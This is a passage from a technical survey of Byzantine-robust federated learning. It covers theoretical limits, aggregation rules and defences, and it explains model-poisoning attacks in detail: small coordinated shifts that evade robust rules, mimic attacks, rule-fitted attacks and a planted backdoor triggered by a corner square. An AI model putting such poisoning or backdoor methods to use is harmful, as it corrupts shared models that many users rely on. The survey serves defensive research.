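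Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

δ < 1 / (2 + B²)

The breakdown point is the familiar limit of one half when B = 0, and it falls to one quarter when B² = 2, where the benign spread can be about 1.4 times the length of the mean gradient.

A simplified version of their construction shows how malicious clients can cause unlimited error when they make up only a quarter of the total. Suppose there are four clients. The loss of client 1 is a steep bowl with its lowest point at z, and that of client 4 is an equally steep bowl with its lowest point at 0. The losses of clients 2 and 3 are flat, so their gradients are zero everywhere and provide no information about where the optimum is. The best model for the three honest clients is z if client 4 is malicious and 0 if client 1 is. The server cannot tell which client is malicious, and z can be any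 distance from 0, so the error has no limit.

The gradients of the honest clients here are some vector g for one client and zero for the other two. Their mean is g/3 and their variance is 2‖g‖²/9, twice the squared length of the mean, so B² is 2, as the formula requires. More generally, suppose a share p of the honest clients have gradient g and the rest have gradient zero. Then B² = (1 − p)/p, and the breakdown condition becomes

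f < p · (n − f)

No aggregation rule can guarantee anything about a parameter unless malicious clients are fewer than the honest clients whose data affects that parameter, so an honest majority overall is not enough. For example, if only 50 of 1,000 honest clients write in a certain dialect, and the others' data has no effect on the parameters for that dialect, 50 malicious clients are enough to remove any guarantee for those parameters.

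The full proof gives the middle group a slight curvature, 1/K, instead of none. At or above the breakdown point, K can grow without limit, and the distance between the two candidate optima grows with it. Below the breakdown point, the dissimilarity condition caps K, which leads to a finite lower bound:

squared gradient ≥ (G²/4) · δ / (1 − (2 + B²)δ)

| B² | Breakdown point | Lower bound, 10% malicious | Lower bound, 20% malicious |
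|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.031 G² | 0.083 G² |
| 1 | 33% | 0.036 G² | 0.125 G² |
| 2 | 25% | 0.042 G² | 0.250 G² |
| 3 | 20% | 0.050 G² | no guarantee possible |
| 8 | 10% | no guarantee possible | no guarantee possible |

### How close existing rules come

Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If clients send full gradients and the server uses a rule with coefficient κ, the squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

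κG² / (1 − κB²) + (a term that shrinks like 1/T)

as long as κB² is below 1. With the smallest conceivable coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition on κB² becomes δ < 1/(2 + B²), and the first term is exactly four times the lower bound. An ideal rule would therefore reach the breakdown point, with an error of the best possible order.

Allouah and colleagues know of no such rule. Nearest neighbour mixing, described in the previous section, brings κ down to the right order, but its constant is too large to reach the full breakdown point. For B² = 2, where the limit is 25 percent, the condition κB² < 1 guarantees convergence up to a malicious fraction of 6.7 percent for the trimmed mean and 14 percent for the rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose. Nobody has proved how these rules behave between those figures and 25 percent, and they may do better than their guarantees.

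The error bounds leave a similar gap. With 4 malicious clients among 20 and B = 0, the trimmed mean's guarantee allows a remaining gradient of 1.63G, while the lower bound is 0.29G. Ruan and colleagues prove that gradient descent with κ-robust rules in general cannot avoid an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²), so sharper analysis that uses only a rule's κ will not close this gap. Progress requires rules with a smaller κ or proofs that use more detailed properties of a particular rule.

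Allouah and colleagues compared the breakdown point with an experiment on MNIST. Ten honest clients held images of one digit each, and between one and nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, each applied after nearest neighbour mixing, all failed once the malicious fraction exceeded a quarter. This fits a breakdown point well below one half. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the experiment could not test fractions between 23 percent (three malicious clients) and 29 percent (four), and the failure of four rules does not show that every rule would fail.

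Another of their experiments shows that training can succeed where the guarantees are weak. In a least-squares problem with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones, mixing followed by the trimmed mean still trained a useful model under four standard attacks. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the dissimilarity condition always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any client's loss and μ is, roughly, the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L is only ten times μ, B² is 19 and the breakdown point is below 5 percent. However, a much smaller B² may satisfy the condition for a given dataset. The impossibility proofs also use the least favourable honest clients' losses that the condition allows, and real data may be more favourable.

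### Small biases hidden in sampling noise

A different limit applies when all clients draw from the same distribution, so that ζ is zero and only sampling noise separates honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues prove it in *Learning from History* for memoryless rules, which use only the current round's updates and keep no record of who sent what before. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are all of this kind. However long training runs, there are problems with curvature μ on which such a rule keeps an error in the loss of order

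δσ²/μ

The proof again uses two situations, here with 1,000 clients, of which up to 100 may be malicious. In the noisy case, all 1,000 are honest. Each client's gradient is usually μx, but with probability 1/60 it is μx − 7.7σ because the client drew an unusual batch. About 17 clients send the unusual value in a typical round, and these rare values shift the true mean gradient by 0.13σ.

In the attack case, honest clients always send μx. In each round, about 17 of the 100 malicious clients send μx − 7.7σ, and this number varies as it would by chance. The lists of values in the two cases look alike in every round, but the two optima are 0.13σ/μ apart, so a memoryless rule must miss one of them by at least half that distance.

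The shift of 0.13σ is much smaller than the noise in a single honest update and would do little harm in one round. But it adds up over many rounds, while honest noise largely cancels. When μ is small, the loss is nearly flat and little pulls the model back, so the error grows as μ shrinks.

In a one-round version of the argument, the same paper shows that every rule has a squared error of order δρ² on some input, where ρ² is the bound on distances between benign updates in Karimireddy and colleagues' definition of robustness. That definition therefore cannot be tightened except in its constant c. For this kind of input, the bounded-harm claim holds with harm of order δρ², which no rule can reduce to zero.

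### Using history

A server that records which client sent each value can easily tell the two situations apart. After 1,000 rounds of the noisy case, each client has sent the unusual value about 17 times. After 1,000 rounds of the attack case, 900 clients have never sent it and 100 have sent it about 167 times each.

The server doesn't need to keep the record if clients send momentum instead of single gradients. Averaging over rounds shrinks the noise in honest updates but not a persistent bias. In the example, an average over 1,000 rounds reduces honest noise from σ to about 0.03σ, while a malicious client that averaged its own reports honestly would end up 1.3σ from the honest value. The client can send something else, but to blend in it has to stay close to a much tighter group of honest updates.

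Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls roughly like

σ · √( (1/n + δ) / T )

and so tends to zero. Malicious clients can still slow training down. With 25 clients and no attackers, the bracket is 0.04. If a fifth of them are malicious it is 0.24, so reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds, constants aside. With more clients the 1/n term shrinks, but δ does not.

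Using clients' past updates helps only if the same clients stay malicious throughout training. If the malicious set can change each round, the limit of order δσ²/μ applies to every algorithm, whether or not it uses past updates. An attacker who can register under new identities could exploit this, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

Another problem in large federations of phones is that clients rarely return. At the scale of the next-word experiment by McMahan and colleagues, the server would choose a given phone about once in 2,500 rounds, so the phone's running average would consist of gradients for models the server had long since replaced. The defence is much better suited to hospitals that take part in every round.

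Memory doesn't remove the limit for heterogeneous data either. An honest client with rare data sends unusual updates in every round, as a persistent attacker does. In the analysis by Ruan and colleagues, momentum removes the error from σ² but not the error from G². Gaucher and colleagues observe that when clients send exact gradients, plain gradient descent with a good memoryless rule already achieves an error of the best possible order, so the server gains little from knowing which client sent each update. The server needs this information when clients draw random batches from the same distribution.

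### Models that fit every client's data

The ten-client argument depends on the model that is best for eight clients being wrong for the other two. A model with enough parameters may fit all the data at once. Every honest client's gradient is then zero at the same point, and G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if G is zero and B² is small enough, training can reach the exact optimum despite the malicious clients. As the model improves, the honest gradients all shrink, so a malicious client has to send smaller and smaller updates to stay among them.

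Their theorem requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in their definition of robustness. For the geometric median, applied after averaging updates in random groups, the smallest c their proofs give is 16. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, B² must be below about 0.01, so honest gradients may typically differ from their mean by no more than about a tenth of its length. The later bound by Allouah and colleagues is much less strict. When G = 0, it requires only that κB² < 1. For the trimmed mean with 2 malicious clients among 20, this allows a spread of up to 1.09 times the length of the mean.

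Robust aggregation can fail even when one model fits every honest client. Suppose the data of eight honest clients affects only one parameter, and the data of two others affects only a second. One model can fit all ten, but only a fifth of them contribute to the second parameter's gradient, so B² is 4 and the breakdown point is one sixth. Allowing for 2 malicious clients in 10 exceeds that limit. A median would discard the two clients' updates in every round, so the second parameter would never change.

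Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect of model size by widening the layers of a small image-recognition network. The larger models reached a lower training loss with malicious clients present, and the measured B² fell as the network grew. This suggests that larger models ease the conflict, at least on MNIST.

Some conflicts between clients' data remain however large the model is. If one person always follows "see you" with "tomorrow" and another with "later", no single model can predict both with certainty from those two words. Phones also limit how large a model can be. The theorem covers only the loss on honest clients' data, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by inputs that no honest client holds.

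### Redundant data

The conflict also disappears if the honest clients' data overlap so much that any n − 2f honest clients, taken together, have the same single best model as all the honest clients. The server can then find that model exactly by searching for a group of n − f clients in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same best model. Such a group exists, since n − f honest clients form one. Any group like this contains at most f malicious clients, so at least n − 2f of its members are honest, and their best model is also the best model for all the honest clients.

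The ten-client example fails this condition because removing the two unusual clients moves the best answer from 0.2c to 0. With 20 clients and up to 4 malicious, any 12 honest clients must lead to the same model as all 16, so any kind of data that affects the model must be held by at least five honest clients. The condition therefore excludes benign clients with rare data, who are the source of the difficulty.

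The search also takes a lot of computation, because there are 125,970 ways to choose 12 clients from 20 and the server may have to train a model for each. Practical algorithms need a faster method, and finding one is not straightforward. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, credits earlier work on comparative gradient elimination with insight into the need for redundancy, but points out that this rule can fail to converge even on homogeneous data.

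In a data centre, the operator can create redundancy by giving the same examples to several machines. Karimireddy and colleagues note that coding schemes built on this idea can correct malicious results, but that they don't work in federated learning, where the data stays with clients the server does not control. Any redundancy must already exist in the clients' data, which is plausible for hospitals with similar patients and scanners but much less so for people's private messages.

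### A list of candidate models

When half or more of the clients in a round may be malicious, no aggregation rule can guarantee a result close to the honest update, even if all the honest clients send the same one. If five clients send 0 and five send c, either group could be the honest one, and c can be arbitrarily large. Random client selection can produce such rounds even if malicious clients are a minority of the population.

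In list-decodable learning, the server returns a short list of candidates instead of a single answer, and guarantees only that one of them is close to the right answer. If at least a share α of the clients are honest, the list may need about 1/α entries. For example, if at least three of nine clients are honest, three might send −c, three 0 and three c. Any of these groups could be the honest one, so the server needs to list all three values. If honest updates lie close together, the server can find the candidates by looking for separate clusters that each contain at least a third of the clients. There can be at most three such clusters.

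Returning a list also works in the original ten-client example, where malicious clients are a minority. A list of the two candidates 0 and 0.2c contains the exact answer in both the rare-data case and the attack case.

Someone still has to choose a model from the list. A small set of trusted examples may be enough, since it is only needed to compare a few finished candidates, not to train a model. Alternatively, each client can keep the candidate that works best on its own data, but then the clients no longer share a single model. Heterogeneous data also makes the candidates harder to find, because honest clients may split into several groups, some too small for their model to be included in the list.

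Repeating the procedure in every round is impractical. A server that kept three candidates per round and continued training from each would have 59,049 models after ten rounds. It would have to either discard most of them along the way, which again requires telling good models from bad, or train a few models separately from start to finish and produce the list only at the end.

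## Simulations with identically distributed data

When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, benign updates differ only through sampling noise. No honest client has rare data that a filter could mistake for an attack, so malicious updates are easier to detect than when clients' data differ. Still, two 2019 papers described small malicious shifts that get past Krum and the median, and the attack in one of those papers also defeated the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Later defences recovered much of the lost accuracy by comparing updates over many rounds, or along the direction that malicious updates share.

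### Large vectors

The first papers on robust aggregation tested it against conspicuous attacks, such as large random vectors or a reversed gradient. Krum withstood the strongest attack that Blanchard and colleagues tried on it, in which the attacker "proposes the opposite vector, scaled to a large length" (quoted in Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019, *Fall of Empires*).

Suppose a model has d parameters and benign updates have independent noise with standard deviation σ in each. Two benign updates then lie about σ√(2d) apart, and when d is large this distance hardly varies from pair to pair. A random vector with ten times the noise lies about σ√(101d) from every benign update, about seven times as far, so a rule based on distances will almost always detect it.

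In these experiments, the malicious updates were far from the benign ones because the experimenters had chosen them that way. Training recovered once the server ignored them, which seemed to confirm the separability assumption. Yin and colleagues also tested their aggregation rules against a subtler attack, in which malicious clients trained on wrongly labelled digits, and the rules withstood that too. Xie and colleagues think it very likely that the resulting values fell on both sides of the benign ones, where they do little to move a median.

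### A shift of one standard deviation

Baruch and colleagues set out to refute the belief that an attacker must make large changes to at least some parameters. In their experiments, every malicious client sent the same vector, which differed from the benign mean by about one standard deviation in each parameter.

If the noise is normal, about one benign value in six lies more than one standard deviation above the mean. With 41 benign clients, six or seven benign values therefore lie further above the mean than the malicious value. Checking one parameter at a time gives no grounds for treating the malicious value as an outlier.

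Distances between whole vectors don't reveal the shift either. A vector shifted by σ in every parameter lies σ√(2d) from a typical benign update, the same distance that separates two benign updates. Because the malicious updates are identical to one another, their Krum scores are lower than those of the benign updates.

Identically distributed data helps the attacker. Malicious clients hold a sample from the same pool as everyone else, so they can estimate the mean and spread of benign updates without seeing any other client's update.

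Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients, the smallest number with which Bulyan tolerates 12 malicious ones. They trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one with about a million on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the networks reached 96.1 percent accuracy on MNIST and 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10. In the main CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of the clients were malicious and the shift was 1σ.

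| Rule | Shift of the output (calculated) | Reported drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ to 0.9σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

The reported drops must be relative, because a model with 59.6 percent accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. In percentage points, the losses run from about 17 for the mean to 39 for Krum. Another experiment by Baruch and colleagues supports this reading. They shifted every client's update by 1σ, with no defence, and accuracy fell to 20.9 percent. Krum should do about as badly if it returns a malicious update in every round, and a relative drop of 66 percent from 59.6 percent leaves 20.3 percent.

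The calculated shifts, which assume normal noise and 10 malicious clients out of 51, show how the robust rules made matters worse. The version of the trimmed mean in this experiment keeps the 31 values nearest to the median. These include all ten malicious values, so the 20 it discards are all benign, and the malicious share rises from 20 to 32 percent. Bulyan discards more updates and concentrates the malicious ones further. Krum keeps a single update, which is malicious. Even with only 5 percent of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

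The plain mean did best because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, where 24 percent of the clients shifted their updates by 1.5σ, the average moved by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σ, and accuracy fell only slightly. This result doesn't justify going back to averaging, because a single client can still ruin the mean by sending a very long vector, and an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses can prepare for both the mean and a robust rule.

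A shift of half a standard deviation can do harm because σ here is the noise in one client's update, which in many parameters can exceed the gradient itself. The shift also points in nearly the same direction every round. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the shifts in consecutive rounds, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the sign of the shift every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally, so almost all the harm came from the shifts accumulating.

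Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor with even smaller changes, keeping each parameter within 0.2σ of the benign mean. Under normal noise, 84 percent of benign values would be farther from the mean than that. The backdoor made the model classify images with a bright square in one corner as class 0. With 24 percent of clients malicious, it worked on practically every marked MNIST image and 81 to 95 percent of marked CIFAR-10 images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Under the plain mean, it worked on 37 percent of marked MNIST images and 7 percent of marked CIFAR-10 images. Overall accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one point.

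### Small reversed vectors

Xie and colleagues objected that most guarantees limit only the distance between an aggregation rule's output and the true gradient. Near a minimum, the true gradient is small, so an output within that distance may point backwards. Krum's original theorem rules this out, but only under a noise condition that fails near a minimum.

In their one-coordinate example, six benign clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum returns −0.1, which has the wrong sign, because the malicious values are close to one another and to the benign value 0. The gap between the malicious values and the nearest benign one is smaller than some gaps between adjacent benign values. The median of the nine values is 0.02 and the plain mean is 0.11, so both have the right sign.

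The median has the opposite weakness. If three benign clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious clients send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1. The malicious values are obvious outliers, but the median depends only on the order of the values, so how far away the outliers are has no effect on it.

Xie and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. With 11 malicious clients, Krum failed when the reversed vectors were no longer than the benign mean and succeeded when they were ten times as long. This explains why Krum had succeeded in the earlier experiments of Blanchard and colleagues, whose reversed vectors were long. With 12 malicious clients, the median failed against reversed vectors, and training stopped making progress even when the malicious clients sent only zeros.

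These conditions are harsh, since Krum and the median can in theory tolerate at most 11 and 12 malicious clients out of 25, respectively. The plain mean again works better with the short vectors. When 11 clients send reversed vectors a tenth as long as the benign mean, the plain mean still points in the right direction and is about half as long as the benign mean.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

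A fixed shift of one standard deviation is unlikely to be the most harmful shift a rule accepts. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, searched for the largest shift that each rule would accept. They also tested attacks that do not require knowing the rule. One of these keeps the malicious update no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other, so a distance limit that accepts every benign update also accepts the malicious one.

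The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, when the attacker can see the benign updates. The losses are in percentage points. The middle loss column gives the losses from the more harmful of their two attacks that work without knowledge of the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Lost to Baruch and colleagues' attack | Lost, rule unknown | Lost, rule known |
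|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Krum's accuracy fell to 9.9 percent, about what guessing among ten classes achieves. Hiding the benign updates from the attacker helped little in most cases. For example, Multi-Krum lost 36.8 points of accuracy when the malicious clients knew the benign updates, and still lost 35.3 when they had to estimate them from their own data.

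The defences performed better under other conditions. On MNIST, the median never lost more than 4.4 points. When the server selected only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round, the trimmed mean's largest loss fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points, because many rounds then included few malicious clients. It is harder for malicious clients to influence the model steadily when the server rarely selects the same client.

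In one case, on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, Baruch and colleagues' shift attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the regularising effect of a little noise. Another likely reason is that the malicious update was close to the average of many benign updates, and that average estimates the gradient better than the single noisy update Krum would otherwise have returned.

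### Finding the shared direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded that a defence should look for the direction in which malicious updates deviate together. If noise is independent across parameters, a benign update varies by only σ along any fixed direction, however many parameters the model has. But shifting each of 10,000 parameters by σ moves an update 100σ along the direction of the shift. An update can therefore look ordinary in each parameter and in its distance from other updates, yet be extreme along that direction.

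Their defence, divide-and-conquer, takes a random subset of the parameters and computes the direction in which the clients' updates vary most. It discards a fixed share of the updates, those furthest along that direction on either side. It repeats this on other subsets and averages the updates that it never discarded. The subsets are necessary because finding the direction across millions of parameters would take too much computation.

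On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this defence lost at most 6.1 points under any attack, including one designed against it. The best of the earlier rules, Multi-Krum, lost up to 36.8. The gain was smaller elsewhere. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the defence cut the worst loss from 11.6 to 1.8 points on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. But their results also include an older filter based on cosine similarity that lost at most 3.4 and 2.5 points on these datasets, though it lost up to 47 on CIFAR-10.

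This is the best evidence so far for the separability assumption, at least on identically distributed data. Malicious updates that distances do not reveal can still be separable by another measure. The defence is guaranteed to remove them only if benign updates are independent and identically distributed. Real gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. A malicious shift along a noisy direction is harder to detect, which may explain some of the remaining loss.

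### Averaging over rounds

The other main reply is worker momentum, which avoids the lower bound for memoryless rules by averaging each client's gradients over rounds. This averaging shrinks the benign noise but not a persistent bias.

With β = 0.99, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 199, so its standard deviation falls to about a fourteenth. A malicious shift of 1σ, which used to be unremarkable, now lies 14 benign standard deviations from the mean. The attacker has to make the shift 14 times smaller to stay as well hidden as before.

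*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) analyzes a one-parameter model in which the true gradient changes over time. Momentum reduces the noise by the same factor however the gradient changes, but it lags behind the current gradient because it follows a weighted average of past ones. With β = 0.99, the average reaches back roughly 100 rounds.

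Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first published discussion, in 2021, of how worker momentum helps robust rules. Farhadkhani and colleagues then ran a much broader test, with 7,560 training runs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They combined six robust rules with six levels of momentum and four attacks, including those of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues.

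Five clients were malicious, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. Robust rules with momentum (β = 0.99) reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, the attack by Baruch and colleagues still did serious damage. Momentum alone was not enough. Comparative gradient elimination, which lacks the robustness property that Farhadkhani and colleagues require, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

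### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues paired worker momentum with a new rule, centred clipping, which discards no update. It starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's output, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

output = v + (1/n) · sum of (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The rule leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance τ of v, and otherwise shortens its difference from v to length τ. Each client can therefore move the output by at most τ/n, and five malicious clients out of 25 can together move it by at most 0.2τ. The rule relies on the bounded-harm claim rather than on identifying malicious clients. Momentum makes this claim more plausible because it allows a small τ without cutting off much of the benign updates.

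Karimireddy and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and a deeper network, ResNet-20. Five clients were malicious in most tests, and 11 in the test of Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every case. Under the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, centred clipping came "very close to training without attackers".

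Farhadkhani and colleagues got less consistent results. In their CIFAR-10 runs, centred clipping with β = 0.99 largely withstood Baruch and colleagues' attack but did much worse against a far cruder one, in which clients trained on wrong labels. With β = 0.9, it could perform well. The choice of τ may explain part of the difference, since in Karimireddy and colleagues' theory, τ should shrink as momentum reduces the noise. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the server would have to know the size of the noise in advance to set τ correctly.

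Özfatura and colleagues found a more basic weakness. A malicious client can work out the reference point from the new model, which the server sends to every client. Updates close to that point are not clipped, whatever their direction. Momentum makes the reference point change slowly, so a malicious bias tied to it also stays steady from round to round.

In one of their measurements with β = 0.99, the average cosine similarity to the reference point was 0.75 for malicious updates and 0.3 for the benign average. The benign updates looked more like outliers by angle than the malicious ones did, so a filter that relied on the previous round's direction would have removed the wrong clients.

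With five malicious clients out of 25 and β = 0.99, this attack reduced centred clipping's accuracy by nearly 35 percent on identically distributed CIFAR-10 data and by 40 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Özfatura and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses. On Fashion-MNIST the loss was 5 to 7 percent. The convergence theorem for centred clipping covers at most 10 percent malicious clients, so the result does not contradict it. The original experiments also exceeded that limit, so the theorem did not cover their good results either.

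Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a repair. The server sorts clients by their similarity to the reference point, forms small mixed groups and clips each group's average in turn, moving the reference point each time. An attacker can no longer predict which reference point will apply. With β = 0.9, the repaired rule came close to normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all the attacks they tried, but none of those attacks targeted the repaired rule.

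### Attack and defence since 2024

Newer attacks rely more on coordination across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that earlier attacks did poorly against defences because the malicious clients' updates were consistent only within each round. This fits the sign-reversal experiment, in which Baruch and colleagues' shift did no lasting harm once its direction no longer stayed the same across rounds.

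Combining defences has not solved the problem. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a server that chooses among existing rules during training, so that the outcome does not depend on the worst case of any one rule. The paper also introduces an attack that lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 percent more than earlier attacks, and it warns against regarding existing defences as secure.

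The attacks described so far also assume that malicious clients coordinate, often by sending identical vectors, which a server could look for. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dropped this assumption in *XFED*, where malicious clients share a goal but never communicate. Each has access only to its own device and the models the server sends out. The attack still got past eight defences in tests on six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. Keeping a trusted dataset on the server did help against it, though Mouri and colleagues consider this contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

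Worker momentum has become a standard component of defenses. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines it with Muon, a recent training method that evens out the strength of an update across directions. The server first aggregates the clients' momentum with a robust rule and then applies Muon to the result, which fixes the size of the step separately from its direction. In simulated attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination kept higher accuracy than the tested versions with ordinary gradient descent or sign-based updates. It also did better than ordinary gradient descent on a language model with 38 million parameters, which is larger than the models in the earlier experiments but still small by 2026 standards.

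## Simulations with heterogeneous data

When clients hold different data, robust rules can lose accuracy even if every client is benign, because they discard or override updates from clients with unusual data. Malicious clients can increase this loss merely by copying a benign client. The main remedies make benign updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. They work well when few clients are malicious and less well as the number grows. Against some attacks, the plain mean still does better than the standard robust rules.

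### Accuracy lost without an attacker

In their work on heterogeneous datasets, Karimireddy and colleagues first tested robust rules on MNIST with no malicious clients. They removed images so that each digit had about half as many as the one before it, then sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal block. Their appendix lists 24 clients, although the main text gives 20. With 24, about twelve clients held only the most common digit, six held the second and three held the third. The last three clients shared the other seven digits.

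On heterogeneous data, the plain mean reached 98.75 percent accuracy, Krum 89.90 percent, the geometric median 82.60 percent and the coordinate-wise median 80.36 percent. When each client held a random sample instead, all four rules reached at least 97.7 percent.

The models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy figures understate this failure because the test set was as imbalanced as the training set, with the three most common digits making up 88 percent of the test images. On a test with equal numbers of each digit, a model that could recognize only three would get about 30 percent right.

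The coordinate-wise median illustrates the cause. Half of the clients hold the most common digit and send similar updates. If their values for a parameter are close together, at least one of the two middle values in the sorted list is theirs. The three clients with the rare digits can shift the median slightly by lying on one side or the other, but how far out they lie has no effect.

Larger batches prevent such losses when all clients sample from the same pool, but they don't help here because a client that holds no sevens will never have any in its batch.

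Centred clipping reached 98.78 percent, as good as the mean. It gives exactly the mean if no update exceeds the clipping radius, which may often have been the case in this test.

Milder heterogeneity reduces accuracy less, but the loss can still be large on harder tasks. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) sent half of the images of each class to one group of clients and spread the other half over the remaining groups. Without an attack, the error rates on MNIST were 4 percent for the mean, 6 percent for the trimmed mean and the median, and 11 percent for Krum. On CH-MNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, they were 9 percent for the mean, 17 percent for the trimmed mean and the median, and 29 percent for Krum.

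### Copying a benign client

Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack for heterogeneous data. Every malicious client copies the update of one chosen benign client. The separability assumption fails here even in principle, because the malicious update is identical to a benign one. A server could discard duplicate updates, but malicious clients could evade this check by altering their copies slightly.

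The attack was tested on MNIST with equal numbers of each digit. Twenty benign clients held sorted blocks of images, so each digit belonged to about two clients, and five malicious clients copied one of the twenty. Under the plain mean, the copied client's digit rose from 10 to 28 percent of the total weight, and each of the other nine fell from 10 to 8 percent. The model still learned all ten digits and reached 92.73 percent accuracy.

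Krum does far worse because it selects the update with the closest neighbours. Five of the 18 distances in the copied update's score are zero, so it will have the lowest score in most rounds unless another client's neighbours are much closer. The model then trains mainly on one client's data. Krum reached 37.33 percent accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 64.27, the geometric median 78.93 and centred clipping 91.53. When the clients held random samples, the attack did little harm, and every rule stayed above 90 percent.

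The robustness guarantees still hold in this experiment, but they allow an error proportional to the spread of the benign updates. When each client holds examples of only one digit, an error of that size can ruin the model.

### Attacks fitted to a rule

Fang and colleagues studied malicious clients that tailor their updates to the server's aggregation rule. The attacker tries to move each parameter in the opposite direction from the one it would have taken without the attack. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the malicious values lie at or just beyond the edge of the benign range. Against Krum, the malicious updates lie close to one another, which improves their scores.

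Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious. The table shows the percentage of test images that a neural network misclassified when the attacker could see the benign updates and when the attacker had to estimate them from the malicious clients' own data.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Benign updates hidden | Benign updates visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 |
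| MNIST | Median | 6 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 9 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29 | 73 | 81 |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 17 | 69 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST | Median | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real updates raised these error rates by at most 8 points, so updates within the benign range do little harm if they have no consistent direction.

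An attack designed against one aggregation rule can fail completely against another. In a test with a simpler model on MNIST, the attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error from 14 to 70 percent, but raised the trimmed mean's only from 12 to 15 percent. The attack designed against the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged. Keeping the rule secret would therefore help somewhat, although both attacks reduced the median's accuracy.

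Fang and colleagues also varied the heterogeneity of the MNIST data. Error under attack rose with heterogeneity for the trimmed mean and the median, and fluctuated for Krum. They suggest that more diverse benign updates leave more room for an attack. But error without an attack rose as well, so the attack does not account for the whole increase.

For the defence, the server had 100 labelled images. It computed the aggregate with and without each update, then removed the 20 updates that most increased the loss on these images. The error of the trimmed mean fell from 23 to 12 percent, the same as without an attack, but Krum's fell only from 72 to 58 percent. This is probably because Krum returns a single update. If the server leaves out one malicious update, Krum can return a nearly identical one, so the loss hardly changes and the defence fails to detect the malicious update.

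### Averaging in random groups

If the spread of benign updates is the problem, the server can try to reduce it before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s and averages each group. It then applies the robust rule to these averages.

Averaging s benign updates divides their variance by s. If the expected squared distance between two benign updates is at most ρ², the expected squared distance between two such averages is at most ρ²/s. Averaging also leaves the mean of the benign updates unchanged in expectation. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share can rise from δ to as much as sδ.

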